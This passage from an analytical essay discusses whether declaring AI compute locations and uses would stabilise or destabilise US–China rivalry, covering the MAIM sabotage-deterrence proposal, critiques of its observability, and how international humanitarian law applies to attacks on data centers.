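Epoch AI estimates that its public map covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. That figure can't be used as *k* because it is global rather than specific to one country. A major power also knows more than the public map shows, and only its own government could estimate how much more.

Even for a single pair of rivals, *k* depends on which chips are counted. The newest chips tend to be in large, conspicuous campuses, so a major power probably knows of a larger share of a rival's frontier hardware than of all its AI chips. If *d* is 0.9 and *k* for frontier hardware is already 0.95, a perfect list could lower the surviving share by only about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 27 points if *k* is 0.7. Governments have good reason not to publish their own estimates of *k*, since a rival could use them to work out how much it had hidden.

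### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Some strategists think rivals *should* be able to sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Fear of sabotage by rivals would discourage a state from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. The rivals might start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and strike data centers as a last resort.

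The threat is believable only if each side can find the other's computing capacity and recognize a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja think finding the capacity is feasible because frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily. They suggest fully autonomous AI research by AI systems as an example of a line that states shouldn't cross. They cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

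Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70%), that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that the threat works as its supporters expect. The numbers are personal judgments, but they show that the proposal depends on much more than finding data centers.

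Washington think tanks have also taken up this kind of planning. Jacob Stokes wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AI with human-level abilities could affect competition between the United States and China. According to a *South China Morning Post* article quoted by the blogger ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes urged American agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or military strikes against Chinese data centers. Knowing a data center's address would not be enough to justify an attack.

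### Could rivals see enough?

Three RAND researchers replied soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Mazarr's summary, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from an acceptable one. In their view, each government would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

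Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because new algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. The United States might also make the opposite mistake if it saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and concluded that China was racing toward superintelligence.

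A compute declaration would help with only one of these mistakes. If China declared, and inspectors confirmed, that the chips were for a cloud service, the United States would have less reason to panic. But the declaration would give the most detail about what rivals can already see best, and a list of chips wouldn't have revealed DeepSeek's better algorithms.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They recommend verification as one way to reduce the danger, and expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept it. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it can't detect violations without the access that the threat is supposed to secure. States could avoid this problem by agreeing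 on declarations before anyone threatened sabotage, but they would then need another reason to agree.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals could monitor chip production and concentration more easily than what an AI system was doing. Under such a rule, a compute declaration would be central to both compliance and enforcement, because a rival could use the same entry to check that a cluster was within the limit and to find it if it grew.

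### Would more visibility prevent attacks or invite them?

Supporters of MAIM think mutual exposure is stabilizing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic, whereas states that could see and damage each other's projects would have less to gain from a bid for dominance. Delaney writes that someone who preferred this approach might recommend measures such as putting data centers in remote places and using less than the strictest possible cybersecurity. Rivals could then follow a project's progress, and would be more likely to respond with a cyberattack than with missiles. A compute declaration would fit well with those measures.

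Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Nuclear peace lasted because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, but MAIM would make attacking first a standing policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress and to make their own systems hard to disable, partly by dispersing and concealing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

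Mazarr's plan has some internal tension, because it recommends concealment but also calls for the greatest possible knowledge of AI programs in China. If China followed the same advice, the United States would know less. Dispersal and protection are easier to combine with declarations than concealment is. If a state declared 500 scattered sites and an attacker could destroy only a tenth of their combined capacity, 90% would survive even if the attacker had a perfect list.

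Better computer security could make a list of data centers more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Locations would then matter more, because a missile strike, unlike a cyberattack, requires knowing where the data center is. The paper also predicts that frontier development will eventually no longer require large data centers, which would make a list of them less useful to both attackers and inspectors.

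There is little evidence to settle this dispute. Abecassis describes the closest thing to a test, a handful of tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects. AI development slowed on both sides but never stopped. Players in a game don't face real retaliation, so the exercises are better evidence that governments might try sabotage than that they could keep it under control.

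The disagreement matters little for the declared locations of famous campuses, but more for declarations of what a cluster is used for. Those could reassure a government that a new cluster was harmless, or show it which cluster to sabotage.

### Declared use and the laws of war

A declaration of use could also affect whether an attack was lawful. International humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. According to UNIDIR, a data center is one only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A data center that serves both an army and ordinary customers may qualify, but having a large number of chips is not enough to make it a military objective.

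If a state declared that a site did military work, an attacker would have strong evidence for the first part of the test, but the second part would still depend on the situation at the time of the attack. The law also prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander would need to consider which hospitals, banks or emergency services relied on the same computers. A chip register would probably not list those services.

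Having backup sites doesn't legally protect a data center from attack. UNIDIR holds that an assessment of the military advantage of an attack must not depend on whether other facilities could take over the work. A state that spread its military computing over ten declared sites would be harder to disarm, but it couldn't claim legal protection for each site on the grounds that the other nine would keep running.

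Declaring a site civilian wouldn't guarantee its protection, because protection depends on how the owner uses the site or intends to use it. The declaration might be false, or the army might have started using the site since. But if inspectors had recently confirmed civilian use, an attacker would find it harder to claim that it mistook the site for a military one. Iranian media described the March strike in Bahrain as a way to learn what role Amazon's data centers played. A verified declaration of use would have either undermined that excuse or, if it showed military use, given Iran a stronger one.

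States must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. UNIDIR leaves open whether this requires them to keep military and civilian data centers physically separate. If states kept them separate, declaring each building's use could help an attacker spare the civilian buildings, but it would also identify the military ones. If a cloud company ran both kinds of work in the same hall, declaring mixed use could expose its civilian customers to attack, and declaring purely civilian use would be false.

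An army may rent computing capacity in a country that isn't at war. UNIDIR warns that its enemy might then feel compelled to attack infrastructure on neutral territory. A register that named foreign military users would show an attacker which neutral countries hosted them. Governments that want to attract foreign data centers therefore have a reason to keep customers' names out of any shared file, or to refuse military customers.

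The extra detail in a declaration would not make it lawful to attack a rival in peacetime to stop it from building superintelligence. The UN Charter generally prohibits force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, though they concede that few people yet see building it as a grave escalation. A declaration might prove that a state was assembling an enormous training cluster, but doing so isn't an armed attack under the ordinary reading of the Charter.
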